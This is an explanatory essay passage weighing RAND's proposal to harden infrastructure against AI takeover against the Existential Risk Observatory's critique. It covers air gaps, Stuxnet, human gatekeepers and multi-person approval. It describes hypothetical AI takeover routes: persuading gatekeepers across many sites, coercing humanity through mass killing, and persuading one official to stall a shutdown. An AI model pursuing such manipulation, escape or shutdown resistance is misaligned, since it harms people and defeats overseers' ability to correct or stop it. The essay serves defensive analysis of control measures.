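The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* that this kind of protection would be harder and slower than RAND suggests. It points out that people have already beaten several of the safeguards RAND recommends. For example, Stuxnet reached a plant with no internet connection, and a person who knows a key can give it away. The Observatory objects in particular to RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might be enough to keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

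Stuxnet supports both positions to some extent. The physical barrier forced the worm's makers to rely on a human carrier, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater would predict, but an unwitting carrier may have been enough. If a barrier forces an AI to go through people, its protection depends on those people not helping the AI, even unknowingly.

The Observatory is also concerned about time. RAND says engineers would need to evaluate their defences repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years. If AI systems improved much faster than that, each evaluation would be out of date before the engineers finished it. The Observatory doubts governments would begin in time, since many leaders do not yet believe the danger exists.

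The greatest difficulty may be how much people would have to secure. The Observatory describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1% of humanity to frighten everyone else into submission. To prevent this, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars. Even then, an AI might invent a weapon that nobody had guarded against. Cryptography can protect known machines from unauthorised commands, but it can't stop an AI from using machines it designs and builds itself.

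The Observatory still wants people to attempt hardening because, if it succeeded, it would also protect against an AI that faithfully served a terrorist or a dictator. Alignment work at the leading companies would not protect against that, since criminals could download an open model and remove its safety training. Much of the hardening work would also help against human attackers, which seems a strong reason to do it even if it could never stop a superintelligence.

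Both sides consider people the weak point but disagree about how weak they are. The Observatory describes an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, but not always. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and may expose the attacker. They recommend requiring several people to approve any important action, which the Observatory considers the most promising part of RAND's proposal.

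The advantage is easy to calculate if the people decide independently. Suppose that an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person to open a secure system. If five people all have to agree, its chance of success is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

That is excellent protection for one site, but if the AI tried the same thing at 10,000 sites, it would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. It would also fail at nearly all the others, and some of the people it approached would probably report it. Whether those reports led to action would depend on somebody connecting them, because each one alone might look like ordinary attempted fraud.

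The same arithmetic works against people when they want to shut something down. If five officials all have to approve a shutdown, the AI needs to persuade only one of them to refuse or wait. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each official, it has a 67% chance of persuading at least one. It might not have to lie, because a shutdown would hurt people and the evidence might be uncertain.

The safest arrangement would therefore require several people to approve giving an AI more access, but let any one of them revoke that access. OpenAI has a similar rule for unresolved alerts, which stops a run unless staff clear it. The rule is practical for a company because a false alarm delays research by only a few hours. If one person could turn off a country's electricity, false alarms would kill people, and the AI could cause a blackout by fooling a single official.
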